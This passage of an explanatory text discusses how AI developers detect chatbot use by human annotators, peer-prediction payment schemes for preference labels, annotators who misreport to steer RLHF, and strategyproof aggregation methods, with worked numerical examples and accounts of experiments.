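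Companies that train models also use human reviewers. Cox obtained an internal document from a project in which contractors review other contractors' work for OpenAI. It forbids reviewers to use AI detection software, which it calls unreliable, and tells them to judge the overall pattern of an annotator's work. Reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI, and work done very quickly. They must not tell annotators what made them suspicious, because that would help people hide their use of AI. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI.

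On Prolific, penalties are much rarer. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the submissions made with ChatGPT's help, almost exactly the rate for other submissions. They also found that workers were paid in all 60 cases where the study had explicitly banned AI and a payment decision had been made.

Chatbot use is harder to detect in preference reports than in written answers because a click has no writing style. About half of the affected submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' study involved choices, ratings or other bounded answers, which Prolific's detector for chatbot-written text doesn't cover. An annotation website can record when someone copies the responses, as *Whose Assessment of Distress?* did, but annotators can avoid this by taking a screenshot. Since a few people are responsible for most of the use, Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining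 evidence about each worker across many studies. Without the heaviest 5% of users, the rate of use in their data would have fallen from 1.0% to 0.4%. A developer could also look for annotators who agree with a particular chatbot far more often than their colleagues do, though some of them may reach the same judgments without using it.

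## Paying annotators by comparing their answers with those of others

Golden questions can check annotators only on items whose answers the developer already knows. If annotators disagree about which of two goldfish poems is more helpful, the developer has no answer key to base their pay on. Economists and computer scientists have proposed several schemes, known as peer prediction, that reward honesty by comparing annotators' reports with one another.

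The obvious rule, paying annotators when they agree with a colleague, rewards guessing the popular answer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give an example about product reviews. A product is equally likely to be good or poor. Good products please 85% of customers and poor ones please 45%. A disappointed customer should conclude that the product is probably poor, but there is a 54% chance that the next customer will be pleased. If the website pays for matching the next review, the disappointed customer can expect to earn more by claiming to be pleased.

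The same thing can happen in annotation whenever one answer is much more common than the other. If annotators call 90% of chatbot responses safe, someone who notices a subtle danger may still call the response safe because they expect a colleague to miss it.

### Paying for information instead of agreement

In the method Miller and colleagues published in 2005, people report only their own rating. The website uses that rating to forecast the next person's, and pays them according to the forecast's accuracy. One way to score the forecast is to take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the rating the next person actually reported. The table shows the result for the disappointed customer.

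| Report | Forecast that the next customer is pleased | Score if pleased | Score if disappointed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointed (honest) | 54% | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.69 |
| Pleased (false) | 71% | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |

The false report makes the forecast too optimistic, so an honest one scores better on average. The website can add a constant to make the payments positive. It has to know in advance how common good products are and how often good and bad products please people. A developer rarely has the equivalent figures for a new pair of chatbot responses.

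Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, gets this information from the respondents. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what percentage of the others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{share of people who gave the answer}}{\text{geometric mean of the shares people predicted}}\right)$$

An answer therefore scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a rhymed goldfish poem and 40% prefer an unrhymed one. Those who prefer the rhymed poem predict a split of 75 to 25 in its favor, and the others predict 62 to 38. The geometric means of the predictions are about 70% for the rhymed poem and 30% for the unrhymed one. Annotators who choose the unrhymed poem score $\ln(40/30)$, or about 0.3, although it is the less popular answer, while those who choose the rhymed poem score about −0.15. A separate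 payment rewards accurate predictions.

Annotators earn more by answering honestly because people who hold a view tend to think it is more common than other people do. In this example, both groups would expect their own answer to be more common than annotators predict on average. But annotators have to answer two questions about each pair, and the developer needs many annotators per pair, instead of the usual one, to measure the share who give each answer.

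Later schemes use several questions instead of asking annotators for predictions. One type, introduced in 2013, pays an annotator for matching a colleague on the same question and deducts money for matching the colleague's answer to a different question. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) explains why this removes the reward for always giving the popular answer. Someone who calls every response safe matches the colleague equally often on the same question and on different ones, so the bonuses and deductions cancel out.

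These schemes assume that the questions are statistically interchangeable, but preference comparisons often depend on one another. If most people prefer the rhymed poem to the unrhymed one and the unrhymed one to a haiku, they will probably prefer the rhymed poem to the haiku.

### The bonus–penalty payment

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, turned this dependence into a payment rule. Call the rhymed poem $a$, the unrhymed poem $a'$ and the haiku $a''$. Three annotators each judge one pair:

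- Annotator $i$ compares $a$ with $a'$.
- Annotator $j$ compares $a''$ with $a'$.
- Annotator $k$ compares $a''$ with $a$.

Each report $s$ is 1 if the annotator chooses the poem named first and −1 otherwise. Annotator $i$ receives

$$s_i s_j - s_i s_k$$

The first term is a bonus for giving the same answer as $j$, and the second is a penalty for giving the same answer as $k$. The payment is always −2, 0 or 2 points.

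| Choice by $j$ | Choice by $k$ | $i$ reports the rhymed poem | $i$ reports the unrhymed poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku over unrhymed | Rhymed over haiku | +2 | −2 |
| Unrhymed over haiku | Haiku over rhymed | −2 | +2 |
| Haiku over unrhymed | Haiku over rhymed | 0 | 0 |
| Unrhymed over haiku | Rhymed over haiku | 0 | 0 |

The payment is nonzero only when the colleagues' choices rank the haiku between the other two poems. Annotator $i$ then gains by ranking the other two in the order those choices imply, and loses by ranking them in the reverse order.

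An annotator who prefers the rhymed poem has some evidence that it is good and that the unrhymed one is weak. The haiku is therefore more likely to beat the unrhymed poem than the rhymed one. Suppose the poems' Bradley–Terry scores are 2, 1 and 0, but nobody knows beforehand which poem has which score. If an annotator prefers the rhymed poem, there is a 58% chance that $j$ chooses the haiku and a 42% chance that $k$ does. An honest report then earns 2 points about 29% of the time and loses 2 points about 13% of the time, so it gains about 0.33 points on average. A false report loses about 0.33 points on average, and a random click averages zero.

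The developer can choose what a point is worth. At 30p a point, honest reading earns about 10p more per comparison than random clicking. Single payments depend heavily on luck, but an honest annotator who judged 100 such comparisons would finish with a positive total more than 99% of the time. Adding 2 points to every payment would prevent losses without changing the incentives. (The paper suggests adding 1, which still leaves a possible loss of 1 point.)

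The main practical drawback is that the scheme needs a third response to the same prompt, and comparisons between it and each of the other two. InstructGPT's rankings of four to nine responses would have supplied plenty of these comparisons, but many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt. Chen and colleagues calculate that a developer would need at most six times as many comparisons.

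### The transitivity assumption and the theorem

The payment rule works if preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose people usually prefer $a$ to $a'$ and $a'$ to $a''$. They must then prefer $a$ to $a''$ more often than they prefer either neighbour in the order:

$$P(a \succ a'') > \max\{P(a \succ a'),\ P(a' \succ a'')\}$$

The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies this condition. If three poems have scores of 2, 1 and 0, people prefer each poem to the next 73% of the time and the best to the worst 88% of the time.

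The paper also gives an example in which the condition fails. People prefer each item to the next one 90% of the time, but prefer the best to the worst only 60% of the time. This could happen if the best and worst responses were so different in kind that people found them hard to compare. In this example, an honest annotator would lose about 0.21 points per comparison on average.

The theorem also assumes that the chance of each answer does not depend on which annotator judges the pair. Before reading the responses, annotators must have no reason to expect one to be better than another. They must also care only about their average pay, which excludes anyone trying to steer the trained model.

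Under these assumptions, an annotator whose colleagues are honest always earns less on average by misreporting. A scheme with this property is called incentive-compatible. By the same theorem, honesty pays at least as much as any other rule that everyone might follow, provided nobody could gain by abandoning that rule alone. If everyone clicks at random, they earn nothing on average. The only other rule that pays as much as honesty is for everyone to reverse their answers, which flips all three signs and leaves the payment unchanged.

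Annotators might still earn more in some arrangements where they follow different rules from one another, but Chen and colleagues think these would take too much coordination to arise naturally. They also prove that, if the payment is to work for every triple of this kind, a developer can change it only by changing the size of the points or adding an amount that doesn't depend on $i$'s own report.

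The theorem doesn't account for the effort of reading. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (2025), Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan proposed a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement to encourage both effort and honesty. They defined three properties such a scheme should have, including resistance to everyone giving uninformative answers. When they presented the work, they hoped to prove that their scheme had all three, but had not yet done so.

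### Rankings and annotators who avoid risk

Zhang, Pennock and colleagues show how a payment scheme can reward honesty on average and still tempt some annotators to lie. This can happen when a company rehires only annotators who score above a cutoff, or when an annotator needs a predictable income.

One scheme pays annotators more for matching a colleague on a rare answer. Suppose annotators call 10% of responses unsafe, and a match on "unsafe" earns 10 points while a match on "safe" earns about 1.1. If two honest annotators both say "unsafe" on 6% of responses and both say "safe" on 86%, they each average about 1.6 points per response. An annotator who always says "unsafe" while the other stays honest averages only 1 point, but earns the 10-point reward on 10% of responses instead of 6%. An annotator who needs that reward to reach a cutoff therefore has a better chance of reaching it by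 lying.

In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) proposed a scheme for rankings that avoids this problem. Each annotator ranks several responses. For every pair of responses, the annotator gains a point if another annotator put the pair in the same order and loses a point if the other annotator reversed it. If two annotators rank four poems and disagree about only one of the six pairs, each gains five points and loses one, for a score of four.

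This scheme also pays for agreement, which encouraged the disappointed customer to lie. Most customers were pleased, so "pleased" was the likely answer whatever the reviewer thought. Here, the responses are in a random order, so an annotator who hasn't read them has no reason to expect colleagues to rank one above another. Once the annotator has read them, their own ranking is their best evidence of how a colleague will rank them.

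The scheme assumes that every annotator sees a noisy version of the same true order and is more likely to see any two responses in the right order than in the wrong one. It allows some annotators' judgements to be noisier than others'. It also works with cruder reports, such as a choice of the best three responses or a sorting into good, borderline and bad.

The guarantee is stronger than the one for the bonus–penalty payment. If the other annotators are honest, an honest report gives an annotator at least as good a chance as any false report of reaching any given score, and a better chance of reaching at least one score. This is called stochastic dominance. Annotators should therefore report honestly whether they want to avoid low pay, need to reach a cutoff or enjoy gambling.

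To prove this, Chen and colleagues start from a false ranking and repeatedly swap two neighbouring responses that the annotator believes are in the wrong order. Each swap never lowers the chances of a high score, and the swaps end at the honest ranking.

The scheme needs at least two annotators to rank the same pair of responses. If annotators rank different subsets, the developer also has to score each annotator against one other annotator chosen at random. If the developer instead adds up scores from comparisons with several annotators, truthful reporting may no longer be the best choice for cautious annotators, because a false report may be less likely to receive the lowest possible score.

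### Tests on sushi, music and simulated annotators

Both papers tested their payment schemes on an existing Japanese dataset in which 5,000 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. This is a sensible test for subjective preferences, although the participants weren't paid under either scheme and the researchers instead calculated what each person would have earned.

For the bonus–penalty payment, they selected 249 women of similar age and background who had spent more than five minutes on their rankings, to make the data fit the assumptions better. For each woman, they randomly drew three kinds of sushi and two other people 100 times, then averaged her payments.

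| People | Average payment | Share with a positive average |
|---|---|---|
| Selected women | 0.137 | 76.3% |
| All 5,000 people | 0.138 | 78.5% |

When the researchers replaced everyone's answers with random ones, only about half of the people had a positive average payment. The results were similar without the selection. Honest answers earned more on average, even though about 31% of the selected women's sushi triples violated strong transitivity.

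Nearly a quarter of the selected women would have earned nothing or lost money by answering honestly. With 100 draws each, chance alone would give roughly one woman in six a negative average if everyone's true average were 0.137. Others probably had unusual tastes. Since reversing an answer reverses its payment, these women would have earned more by reporting the opposite of what they liked. The researchers compared honest answers only with random ones, so their test doesn't show how much a person could earn by reporting the popular choice.

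They also tested a version for social networks on 1,892 users of the music website Last.fm. This version pays people for giving the same answer as a friend and penalises them for matching a stranger. When the question was whether a user listened to Lady Gaga, honest answers gave 76% of users a positive payment, and the average payment was 0.37. With random answers, about half of users had a positive payment and the average was almost zero. The results for honest answers were weaker when the question was about the Beatles, with 68.5% of users receiving a positive payment and an average of 0.137. These figures support comparing people with friends who share their tastes, but they aren't evidence about preference comparisons.

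For ordinal agreement, the researchers simulated 25 annotators who ranked 30 items with random errors. Honest annotators were more likely than those who ranked at random to reach any given level of pay, as the theorem predicts. On the sushi data, this held for most levels of pay but not all. People's average pay also fell as the researchers scrambled their rankings further, so careless work lowers the score, as completely random answers do.

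No published trial appears to have tested such payments with people who compare model outputs for a living. The closest recent work, *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), uses models instead of people. It scores a language model's answer by how much it helps a second model predict a third model's answer. This shows that peer prediction can help judge AI systems, but a trial with annotators would also have to test whether they understand the payment rule, believe that their colleagues are honest and respond to small differences in average pay.

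### A minority view on fairness

Both of the newer schemes assume that annotators differ only by chance or in how carefully they judge. Chen and colleagues consider this reasonable for the quality of chatbot responses but doubtful for political opinions. They give the example of phone buyers, some of whom want the newest technology while others want reliability and a low price. An annotator in one group may earn more by lying if their pay depends on the answers of annotators in the other.

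Suppose a user asks how a charity should divide a scholarship fund. One response recommends equal shares, another giving more to poorer applicants, and a third giving most to those with the best marks. Annotators have to say which response is fairer. Of the annotators, 80% rank equal shares first, need second and marks last. The other 20% have the opposite ranking, and everyone knows roughly how common each view is.

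An annotator from the minority compares a response recommending marks with one recommending equal shares. One colleague compares need with equal shares, and another compares need with marks. There is a 64% chance that both colleagues belong to the majority. Their answers then rank equal shares first, need second and marks last, so the minority annotator loses 2 points by honestly choosing marks. There is a 4% chance that both colleagues belong to the minority, in which case the same honest answer earns 2 points. Otherwise the payment is zero.

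$$0.04 \times 2 - 0.64 \times 2 = -1.2$$

The honest annotator expects to lose 1.2 points, while choosing equal shares would earn 1.2. At 10p a point, the difference is £24 over 100 similar comparisons. More generally, if a share $q$ of colleagues holds the annotator's view, an honest answer earns $2(2q - 1)$ points on average, so it pays only if the annotator expects more than half of them to agree.

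Ordinal agreement has the same problem. The minority annotator's honest ranking disagrees with the majority's on all three pairs, so it scores −3 with 80% probability and 3 with 20%. Copying the majority's ranking scores 3 with 80% probability and −3 with 20%. Here the lie is more likely to earn the higher score and can't score lower than the honest ranking's worst result, so even a very cautious annotator does better by lying.

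If everyone in the minority reports the majority's answer to earn more, the developer's data change from an 80–20 split to unanimity. The true split corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score gap of about 1.4 between equal shares and marks, but unanimous reports have no finite best-fitting gap, because a larger gap always fits them better. The developer would see excellent agreement and no sign that a fifth of the annotators disagreed.

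Annotators also often disagree about how long and detailed a response should be, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues found. Someone who likes short answers and has noticed that colleagues prefer long ones has the same reason to misreport, even when the criterion is ordinary helpfulness rather than a contested value.

Bayesian truth serum does better here because it rewards answers that are more common than predicted, so a minority annotator can expect to gain by being honest. But it only works if people's predictions differ in the right way. If everyone correctly predicts an 80–20 split, both answers score zero, and this part of the payment doesn't reward honesty over lying.

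A developer could instead compare annotators with others who share their values, as the Last.fm test did with friends. But someone has to identify the groups, and demographic information predicted individual views poorly in Rastogi and colleagues' image ratings. An annotator whose views are unusual for their group would still lose money by reporting them.

### Agreeing on a shortcut

If annotators all want to earn more, they can coordinate their answers without reading the responses. Under ordinal agreement, everyone could rank the responses in the order they appear on the screen and receive the maximum score. Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the responses separately for each annotator, so that annotators can't coordinate by position. They prove that if annotators have nothing else to coordinate on, no shared strategy pays more than honesty, and only reversing every ranking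 pays as much.

But shuffling doesn't hide features such as length. If honest annotators agree on 71% of pairs, as Lv and colleagues' experts did, each earns 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42 points per pair. If everyone instead ranks longer responses higher, they agree on every pair and each earn a full point. The bonus–penalty payment has the same weakness. When everyone chooses the longer response, the third response has an intermediate length one time in three, so the average payment is 0.67, twice the 0.33 that honest annotators earned in the poem example. The theorems don't rule this out, because they assume that annotators rely only on their own judgements of quality.

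Annotators can settle on the same shortcut without conspiring. If one notices that choosing the longer response pays, others may too, and careful readers then lose money whenever they prefer the shorter one. Annotators could also consult the same chatbot. Two who paste their pairs into it will agree more often than two who read the responses, so paying for agreement could reward the chatbot use that developers are trying to prevent.

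### Comparison with spot checks

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argued in 2016 that peer prediction can make things worse, in a paper that Chen and colleagues cite on this problem. If annotators can coordinate on an easy-to-spot signal such as length, peer prediction always allows an outcome in which nobody does the real work. A developer who can get trusted evaluations of a few items could instead pay annotators for matching those evaluations and pay a flat rate for the other items. The researchers showed that this simple scheme can give stronger incentives than many peer-prediction schemes while using fewer trusted evaluations.

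Suppose, for example, that a careful reader agrees with a trusted expert on 80% of pairs, while someone who always picks the longer response agrees on 60%. Reading carefully costs the annotator the equivalent of 5p per pair in time and effort. If the developer pays £5 for agreeing with the expert on a checked pair, careful reading earns an average of £1 more per checked pair. If the other pairs pay a flat rate, checking 5% of pairs is enough to cover the cost of reading carefully.

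Suppose the developer also pays 50p for matching a colleague on each unchecked pair, and the colleagues all pick the longer response. A careful reader picks the longer response only 56% of the time, so careful reading loses an average of 22p on each unchecked pair. To compensate, the expert would have to check about 22% of pairs, more than four times as many as without the matching payment.

If the colleagues also read carefully, a careful reader matches them 68% of the time, while someone who picks by length matches them 56%. Careful reading then earns 6p more per pair, which covers the 5p of effort without any expert checks. This is the case Miller et al. had in mind when they suggested combining a website's own information with other people's ratings. They expected this to make the scores more reliable without weakening the incentive to be honest.

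Chen and colleagues acknowledge that low-effort signals are a known problem and that their scheme would work less well where annotators can use them. Spot checks are limited by the need for an expert whose answer deserves to be the standard. Such an expert may exist for judging whether a response contains a factual error. For the scholarship question, however, paying people to match an expert would only replace pressure to agree with the majority with pressure to agree with the expert.

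## Annotators who misreport to steer the model

Annotators who care how the finished chatbot behaves may give answers they don't believe in order to influence it, even if they earn a smaller bonus.

### How one extreme score moves the result

A developer asks five annotators how strict a chatbot should be about facts when it writes poetry, from 0 (not strict at all) to 10 (as strict as an encyclopaedia). Their honest answers are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the developer plans to train the model to match the average. The table shows what happens when the fifth annotator, who wants 6, reports a different number.

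| Fifth annotator's report | All five reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (honest) | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 | 4.8 | 4 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 |

Exaggerating moves the mean 0.8 points closer to what the fifth annotator wants. It doesn't move the median, because the annotator was already above it. This annotator can change the median only by reporting less than 4, which makes the result worse for them. The same reasoning applies to the other four, so a developer who uses the median gives none of the five a reason to lie.

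The median is therefore strategyproof here, which means nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. This depends on everyone having single-peaked preferences: each person has a favourite point and likes the result less as it moves away from that point in either direction. Suppose the fifth annotator wants 6 but thinks 4 is the worst choice, because readers can't tell which lines to trust. They would then prefer 3 to 4, and they can get 3 by reporting 1.

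Annotators can use the same tactics in forced choice. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that standard RLHF implicitly combines reports the way the Borda count does, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. If three annotators rank four poems A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D, poem A wins by 13 points to 12. If one of those two falsely ranks A last, A drops to 11 points and B wins. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the pairwise choices these rankings imply would also score B highest, although three of the five annotators still say they prefer A to B.

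### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that a better voting rule can't solve this problem in general. Their theorem covers rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win, voters may hold any ranking, and no voter can ever gain by misreporting, then the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter's favourite always wins, whatever the others report.

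The theorem depends on each of its conditions. With only two options, a simple majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. The theorem doesn't apply to the median, because single-peaked preferences exclude many rankings. Randomness also helps a little. A developer could draw one annotator at random and follow that person's wishes, which gives nobody a reason to lie but leaves the chatbot's behaviour to chance.

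The first exception does not cover preference comparisons, even though each one has only two responses, because the trained model can produce a huge number of responses and an annotator's answer about one pair affects the scores of many others.

### One strategic annotator in RLHF

Kleine Buening and colleagues applied these ideas to RLHF. In their model, $k$ annotators each compare $n$ pairs of responses. Each annotator scores a response by a weighted sum of its features, such as humour and accuracy, using personal weights, and chooses between responses according to the Bradley–Terry model. A strategic annotator answers as if they had different weights, to get a final model that scores better by their true ones. The developer wants the model with the highest average score by everyone's true weights.

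Some methods designed for annotators with diverse preferences are easy to manipulate. MaxMin-RLHF (2024) chooses the model that is best for the least satisfied annotator. The paper's example has two annotators and two possible outputs, which could be poems. Poem A scores 0.5 for humour and 0.5 for accuracy, while poem B scores 0.75 for humour and 0 for accuracy. Annotator 1 cares only about humour, with weights (1, 0), and annotator 2 cares equally about both, with weights (0.5, 0.5).

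| | Poem A | Poem B |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1, true score | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Annotator 2, true score | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Lower of the two if both are honest | **0.5** | 0.375 |
| Annotator 1, false score | 0 | 0.75 |
| Lower of the two after the false report | 0 | **0.375** |

If both annotators report honestly, the method chooses poem A. Annotator 1 can instead pretend to dislike accuracy, with weights (1, −1), by picking the less accurate response whenever two are equally funny. Poem A then appears worthless to annotator 1, so the method switches to B. Annotator 1's true score rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and annotator 2's falls to 0.375. If the model could alternate between the poems, it would write B four times in seven, and annotator 1 would still gain. A method that protects whoever seems worst off therefore gives annotators an incentive to understate how well a response serves them.

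The loss can be much larger than in that example. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic annotator can cause arbitrarily large misalignment under another existing method, which adds up everyone's estimated scores. A version with five annotators and invented numbers shows how. Four of them care only about accuracy and the fifth cares only about puns, each with a weight of 1. Poem A has an accuracy score of 9.9 and no puns. Poem B has no accuracy, a pun score of 0.1 and a rhyme score of 10, but nobody cares about rhyme. The fifth annotator claims to care about rhyme with a weight of 4, the highest the method allows. This raises poem B's total to 40, just above poem A's 39.6, so the developer trains a model to write poems like B. By the annotators' true weights, poem B's total is only 0.1, compared with 39.6 for poem A.

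This lie works because the fifth annotator can claim a preference as strong as those of four colleagues combined. If the method limited every weight to 1, poem B would get only 10 points and lose. This limit would reduce the damage one person can do, but it wouldn't make the method strategyproof.

Making the method fully strategyproof can, in the worst case, lead to much worse results for the annotators as a group. The researchers show how to turn any election into an RLHF problem by giving each candidate response its own feature. A strategyproof training method would therefore also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must follow one annotator or choose between two fixed outputs. Suppose it always follows the first of five annotators, who values poem A at 1 and poem B at 0.99. The other four value B at 1 and A at 0. The method chooses A, for a total value of 1, when B would have given 4.99.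 With $k$ annotators, the result can be up to $k$ times worse than the best available, or 40 times for a team the size of InstructGPT's.

The theorem rules out a method that is always both strategyproof and close to the best result, however much data the developer collects. It doesn't predict how much a typical project would lose. If annotators largely agree, the loss from following one of them is small.

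### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

To avoid that price, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and settle for a method that is only approximately strategyproof. MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that best explains an annotator's choices. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights separately from that person's own comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, draw a region containing all the weights that are reasonably consistent with the data. More comparisons make the region smaller.
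3. Pick one set of weights from each annotator's region and take the median for each feature. Doing this for every possible combination gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each possible model by whichever of these medians is least favourable to it. This is the pessimistic part, which guards against models that look good only because of estimation errors.
5. Choose the model with the best pessimistic score.

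The key assumption is that the developer can adjust every feature independently, so that, for example, making the model funnier never makes it less accurate. If the estimates are exact, the best model has as much as possible of each feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of each feature with a negative one. In effect, annotators decide by majority vote whether the model gets more or less of each feature. They gain nothing by exaggerating, because a weight of 10 has the same effect as a weight of 1.

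With limited data, estimation errors leave some room for manipulation. The most an annotator can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features, so four times as many comparisons halve it. This also requires each annotator's comparisons to cover every kind of behaviour the final model might have, including behaviour that only a liar would ask for. The guaranteed limit on the loss in quality has two parts, which grow in proportion to

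$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} \quad\text{and}\quad k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Adding annotators reduces the first part but increases the second. To double the number of annotators without increasing the second part, the developer needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

The assumption of independent features often fails for chatbots, and the median is then no longer strategyproof, even with perfect data. In the phone-tracking example, the more helpful answer was also the more harmful one. Suppose three annotators weight helpfulness and safety at (1, 3), (3, 3) and (1, 1), and the model has to trade one against the other. The medians are 1 and 3, so safety counts three times as much as helpfulness. The third annotator wants them to count equally and can get this by reporting (3, 1), which makes both medians 3.

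The method also doesn't account for how strongly people feel. If 60% of annotators like jokes slightly (a weight of 0.1) and 40% strongly dislike them (−1), the median is 0.1 and the model jokes as much as it can, although the average weight is −0.34. Hiring more annotators doesn't help, because the proof that the method approaches the best result relies on the median of a large group being close to its average, which holds when opinions are spread evenly around the middle but not when they are this lopsided.

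### Charging people for their influence

Another approach leaves the training method alone and charges annotators for the effect of their reports. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, have annotators report probabilities and show why charges might be needed. In their example, one annotator thinks response 1 deserves 60% of the preference, while everyone else thinks it deserves 20%. The aggregation rule takes the lowest figure anyone gave for each response, here 20% and 40%, and rescales them to add up to 100%, which gives response 1 a third. If the lone annotator instead reports 87% for response 1 and 13% for response 2, the lowest figures become 20% and 13%, and response 1 gets 60%, exactly what that annotator wanted, even if a thousand others disagree. Park and colleagues attach a cost to each report so that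 honesty becomes the best choice.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, set out such a charge for groups that share a model, such as hospitals in the same city. Each group pays for the harm its participation does to the others:

$$\text{charge}_i = W_{-i}(\text{model trained without } i) - W_{-i}(\text{model trained with } i)$$

Here $W_{-i}$ is the total value of a model to everyone except group $i$, minus the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

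In the two-poem example, ignoring the penalty, suppose the developer adds up the scores, annotator 1 cares only about humour, and annotator 2 now cares only about accuracy. If both are honest, poem A wins by 1 to 0.75. Annotator 2 would have chosen A anyway, so annotator 1 pays nothing. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike accuracy, poem B wins. Annotator 1 gains 0.25 but has to pay the 0.5 that annotator 2 loses, so the lie leaves annotator 1 worse off.

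Sun and colleagues prove that, without charges, a group can nearly always gain by lying. Whatever the other groups report, it can gain by understating the value of its least favourite response, provided it sees some value in every response and doesn't value them all equally. They also simulated two groups sharing a Llama 2 model, one wanting harmlessness and the other humour. Overstating a group's size or polarising its preferences produced a model that suited the group better, but with the charges, reporting truthfully served the group best in every case they tested. The groups were reward models following preset strategies, so the experiment shows that the charges work mathematically but not how people would respond to them.

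Charges suit hospitals already sharing a model's cost better than they suit hired annotators. Calculating them exactly requires an extra training run for each participant, with that participant left out, which would have meant about 40 more runs for InstructGPT. Sun and colleagues suggest two approximations that need less compute. Stopping the extra runs early preserves the incentive to be honest, but some charges may become negative, so the developer has to pay those participants. Reusing models saved partway through the main run takes almost no extra compute but weakens the guarantee of that incentive.

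A bigger problem is that the charge works as intended only if annotators care about the model. An annotator who cares only about their wages gains nothing from influencing it, so any charge is a loss. They lose least by giving a report that changes nothing, which is usually the answer they expect from everyone else. The charge is meant to restrain the few who want to steer the model, but it would push the rest towards the majority view.

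Charges also fail to deter annotators who coordinate their misreports. Suppose three annotators each value poem A at 1 and two each value poem B at 1. If the two both claim to value B at 10, B wins 20 to 3. If either one were left out, B would still win 10 to 3, so neither changes the outcome alone and neither pays anything.

### Giving more weight to accurate annotators

A scheme from May 2026 uses influence itself as the reward. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider people who report on things like traffic. Each person states a probability $q$ that a route is congested, and the platform averages the reports using a weight for each person. When the truth $y$ comes in (1 for congested, 0 for clear), it updates the weight:

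$$w_{\text{new}} = w\left(1 - \alpha(q - y)^2\right)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly weights fall. If someone believes there is a 60% chance of congestion and says so, their expected squared error is $0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$. If they claim to be certain, it is 0.4. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an honest report reduces their weight by 2.4% on average, and the exaggerated one reduces it by 4%. After 50 similar reports, the honest person can expect more than twice the weight of the exaggerator. All weights shrink, but the most accurate people keep the largest share.

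Whether a weighting rule encourages honesty depends on its details. Hao and Duan show that a similar, widely used rule, in which an annotator's weight decays exponentially with their error, encourages annotators to exaggerate. They also show that the common practice of estimating annotators' reliability from their agreement with each other lets them gain influence by siding with the majority.

The scheme works only if someone eventually learns the truth. Road sensors reveal traffic conditions after a delay, but Hao and Duan say that ordinary crowdsourcing has no equivalent. Similarly, no later observation will show which of two poems about a goldfish was more helpful. Expert spot checks could replace the sensors for factual errors, but not for contested questions.

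The annotators in this model also want influence or pay in general and have no particular outcome in mind. An annotator who wanted a specific outcome could build up a large weight by answering thousands of routine items accurately, then use it on the few items they care about.

### Experiments on people who know they are training an AI

This theory assumes that people will change their answers to shape a model. The most direct evidence for this comes from experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing.

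In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people on Prolific each responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6, some apparently from other people and some from an AI. About half read that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. This group rejected offers of $3 or less significantly more often than the others. In a second experiment, some participants learned that only other people would face the AI. They rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to face it themselves, and both groups rejected them more often than people who heard nothing about training.

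Participants sacrificed very little money. One randomly chosen round determined the bonus, and participants received 5% of their winnings from it, so rejecting $3 cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, or 0.6 cents on average. The people training an AI also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, and some may have behaved more fairly because they felt watched.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extended this to five experiments and concluded that people change their behaviour to instil desired routines in AI. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), the change persisted after participants learned that their choices no longer trained anything. That is odd if they were trying to steer the AI. The researchers hadn't asked about motives, and Kool suggested that participants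 might have been following their natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested more directly whether participants were calculating how to profit. This time, the AI would learn how to respond to proposals that people made in a later session. A selfish participant should accept low offers, both to take the money now and to teach the AI to accept low offers later. Participants rejected unfair offers instead, which suggests that they relied more on intuition than on calculation.

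The experiments are good evidence that people behave differently when they know they are training an AI, but weak evidence that annotators calculate their reports as the theorems assume. Participants bargained over small sums rather than comparing chatbot responses. A developer could run a closer test by telling a random half of a group that their preference reports will train a chatbot, telling the other half only that the reports are for research, and comparing the two halves' answers on contested topics.

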